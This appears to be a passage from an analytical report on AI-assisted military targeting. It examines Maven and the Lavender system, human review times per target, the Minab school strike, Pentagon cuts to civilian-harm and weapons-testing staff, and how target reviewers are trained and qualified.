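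The comparison may also be between an exercise and a war. In Scarlet Dragon, soldiers fire at practice targets, and nobody tries to kill the staff or feed them false information. The two totals may also count different kinds of people. The phrase "benefitted from" suggests that the 2,000 included support staff outside the cell. The figure of 20 excludes the employees of at least 21 companies that worked on Maven, some of whom sat beside the soldiers during exercises.

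Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* repeats the comparison but takes it from Probasco, so it adds no independent support. Maven plausibly saves a lot of labour, since without it staff have to collect data, seek permission and match weapons to targets by hand. But a force that cut its targeting staff by 99% based on this figure would be taking a large risk.

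Army leaders hope that Maven will help firing units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, each to choose or dismiss a target. If the 20 people in the corps' cell did that, each would make 50 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds without a break. If two people had to examine every target, each person would have 36 seconds per target. Probasco presents 1,000 decisions an hour as an ambition and does not report that any unit has achieved it.

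### More than 13,000 targets in Iran

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. Steckler reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. They hit more than 1,000 on the first day, according to Washington Post reporting that Military Times cites.

Steckler also cites an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who said that computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process in a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. The official was describing Maven, a programme the agency itself manages, and Steckler does not explain how much human checking each target received.

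The average of 340 strikes a day is about 7% of the number of targets the official claimed could be processed daily. If the official is right, something other than software limited the campaign, which may have been the supply of missiles and aircraft, the number of targets worth attacking, or the time people needed to approve them. Steckler expects human approval to remain a limit but does not say it was the limit in Iran. He adds that the bombing had difficulty producing good strategic results, so the number of targets is a poor measure of what the extra speed achieved.

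There is no public figure for how many people reviewed these targets. People outside the military therefore cannot calculate how many each person checked, but they can estimate how many reviewers a given standard would require. If a careful review takes ten minutes and reviewers work eight hours a day, 100 targets a day need about two reviewers, 1,000 need 21, and 5,000 need 104. The 340 targets that American forces struck on an average day would need about seven. The ten-minute figure is invented, however, and a building in the middle of a town might take a team several hours.

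### Seconds of review in Gaza

The best-known claim about review times comes from an investigation of the Israeli army by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call published in April 2024. The six Israeli intelligence officers he interviewed described a system called Lavender, which had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The officers also said that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

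The army denied this. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

The two sides contradict each other about what the software did. Their accounts of the reviews could both be true, because an army can require independent examination while its officers spend only 20 seconds on it. The officers were anonymous, and the 20-second figure is one person's estimate rather than an average. The army does not appear to have published review times that would settle the question.

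If the officer's account is accurate, a shortage of people probably does not explain the 20-second reviews. Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Reviewing them for ten minutes each would take about 6,200 hours, which 26 people, a small team for an army at war, could do in six 40-hour weeks. One of the officers told +972 that the army did not want to spend manpower and time on junior militants, which would mean the army chose to keep the reviews short.

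### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, an American strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Other counts exceed 175. The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside it. Amnesty International analyzed satellite images and found that the wall separating the school from the base was built sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Military Times.

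The Pentagon has not released the results of its investigation, so most of what is public about the causes comes from leaks. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that an independent inquiry began in March. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said that the findings reached Central Command in April, but that failures going back years needed further examination. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, unnamed sources told The Straits Times that Pentagon leaders intended to hold the report until after the November elections, while an official said that the investigation was still going on.

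The leaked accounts agree most closely about the outdated data. According to The Decoder, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times later, but nobody updated the database. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The satellite images that planners used were seven years old.

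Albergotti's sources say human checks failed too, and blame analysts for missing both changes in the images and public information about the school. The school had a website, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. But the last people to review the target may have had little reason for suspicion, because an old photograph of a building looks normal unless someone compares it with a newer photograph. It is unclear whether anyone carried out the optional vetting.

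Accounts of AI's role have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that human error was more likely. In October, The Straits Times, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reported that Pentagon investigators had found that over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence and outdated images all contributed. The later account may rest on more evidence, but it is second-hand, and The Straits Times does not explain what the over-reliance involved. Even if software did not choose the school, staff may have trusted its output too much to look again, but only the full report could confirm that.

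None of these accounts mentions a finding by the investigators that there were too few people. Someone with the right expertise did notice the change seven years before the strike. More reviewers working from the same record would probably have approved the same target, however long they looked at it. The reviewers lacked the analyst's note, or a colleague whose job was to ask who used the building.

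### Cuts to the people who look for civilians

After a 2021 strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives, the Pentagon wrote a plan to reduce civilian harm. By the start of 2025, it had assigned about 200 people to the work, according to ProPublica. They mapped where civilians lived and worked, helped keep the list of forbidden targets up to date, and examined mistakes after strikes.

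Former staff told ProPublica that about 90% of this effort was gone by March 2026. At Central Command, a team of ten had shrunk to one, although the command refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign. Official documents confirm that there were large cuts, though not every number. The *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), from the Department of War (a name the Pentagon now also uses), puts the staff of the programme's central office at about 40 in January 2025 and nine by the end of September 2025. The report calls this a cut of about two thirds, but by its own figures it was nearly four fifths.

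The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that Pentagon organisations had lost or reassigned many of the programme's other staff, stopped funding its data system and stopped holding meetings of its steering committee. They did this while waiting for the defense secretary to decide on proposals to change the programme. As of April 2026, he had not announced a decision. The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon might no longer comply with its own civilian harm policy, which federal law requires it to have.

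Before the cuts, 15 Pentagon organisations had already reported difficulty hiring qualified people. The programme would have been short of experts for some time even if its funding had continued.

Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that Representative Adam Smith told the Army's leader at a hearing that the cuts broke the law. The under secretary for policy told the inspector general that reviews were under way and disagreed that the Pentagon needed a plan to ensure compliance. ProPublica also describes an argument against the whole programme, which is that the laws of war already protect civilians and extra oversight could make commanders hesitate.

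Former staff believe the programme could have made a difference in Iran because planners would have started mapping civilian sites months earlier and updated the list of forbidden targets. That is plausible, but they are defending work that they or their colleagues lost. The record for the school had also been wrong since at least 2019, so the error went uncorrected even when Central Command had a full team. That team might still have found it while preparing for a particular campaign. No published finding links the cuts to the strike.

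The Pentagon also cut the office that oversees the testing of its weapons. In a May 2025 reorganisation, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered its staff reduced from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader), according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work in the office. These figures amount to a 51% cut. Steckler's figure of nearly 74% may include contractors, but he does not say so.

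In 2025 the office was responsible for 173 weapons programmes, or about 1.8 per staff member, counting administrators, before the cut and 3.8 after it. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the remaining staff took on more programmes than they could handle and some they lacked the expertise to oversee. The staff told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. GAO's summary gives no example of such a weapon and does not mention Maven. When Probasco wrote, a contractor was testing each new version of Maven.

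### What happens to the time saved

Supporters of targeting software argue that it does the searching and paperwork and leaves scarce experts more time for judgement. One of the best examples comes from the civilian-protection office itself, which worked with a company to connect an AI assistant to Maven and tried it with civil-affairs staff at a Scarlet Dragon exercise. The Department of War reports that the staff validated information about the civilian surroundings in 97% less time. At that rate, a task of an hour and 40 minutes would take three minutes. However, the office was reporting on its own tool, and it does not say whether the faster validations were as accurate.

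Software could also have helped with Minab. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can read far more public information than an analyst. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want software to compare every target with services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. That seems a good use of software, although a name missing from a public map does not prove that a building is military.

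The opposing argument is that commanders will use the time saved to attack more targets than experts can properly examine. A fast system would then make the shortage of experts worse, even if it did part of their work. According to The Decoder, the Wall Street Journal warned early in the Iran war that the mechanisms for human review were underfunded.

An invented example shows why both sides can be right about the same software. Suppose 20 people each work eight hours a day, and each target takes one person 30 minutes to prepare and ten minutes to check. Together they can handle 240 targets a day. New software cuts the preparation to three minutes. If commanders still want 240 targets a day, the staff can spend 37 minutes checking each one. If commanders keep the ten-minute check, the staff can handle about 740 a day. If commanders want 2,000 a day, less than two minutes remain for each check.

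The dispute is therefore mostly about what commanders do with the software, and the public figures from Iran do not show which of these cases was closest to the truth. The Pentagon may be able to find out, because Maven sends each request up the chain of command electronically and may already record how long people took to approve a target and how many they rejected. A very short average time, or almost no rejections as proposals increased, would support the critics. Neither measure would have exposed the error in Minab, where reviewers could have taken their time and still used an old photograph.

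### Training and qualifying the users

More time helps only if the person reviewing a target knows what to look for. Probasco briefly describes how the 18th Airborne Corps learned. Engineers from the companies worked beside soldiers and marines, taught them the system and noted what frustrated them. Some also deployed with the corps. In one case, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. In other cases, operators switched algorithms off because their accuracy had fallen. This resembles the relationship Wood recommends between handlers and their systems.

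Giving every user the same experience would be hard. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and estimates that there are now about 80,000, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Most of them probably never judge a target, but those who do can't all have an engineer beside them. Probasco describes no standard course and no test that people must pass before they review targets.

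A more regular system may now be easier to pay for. A CSET notice, *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), records the Pentagon's decision to make Maven a formal programme of record, which normally gives a system a lasting place in the budget. The version Probasco studied had no such guarantee.

On training, she mainly recommends developing officers who understand operations, technology and procurement, and valuing all three skills in assignments and promotions. Such officers could lead the development of the next Maven, but the proposal would not ensure that an ordinary analyst can recognise a bad target. The earlier CSET study of Patriot and Aegis addresses that problem more directly, recommending that organisations set and maintain qualification standards for how well users understand a system. The Pentagon's directive on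 autonomous weapons may not require such standards for Maven, which only proposes targets.

A useful qualification test would include a case like Minab. The trainee would receive a target with an old image and a confident recommendation, and would get a newer image only by asking for it. The test should mix such cases with sound targets. Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, told Albergotti that the balance between people and machines would be crucial to future training. This test would show whether trainees had learned to strike that balance.

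The test would also need regular revision, because developers changed the corps' version of Maven in 90-day cycles. What a user learned about its weaknesses in spring could be out of date by autumn. An hour of retraining every 90 days for all 80,000 users would take about 320,000 hours a year, the working time of roughly 180 people. Retraining only those who review targets would take much less time.

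It would still need instructors. The companies' engineers know the software best, but their employers have an interest in its reputation. The civilian-protection office trained 212 people in the 2025 fiscal year and built a layer for Maven that shows the civilian surroundings of a target. Its staff would be a natural choice to write and teach the part of the test about civilians, but only nine of them were left at the end of that year.
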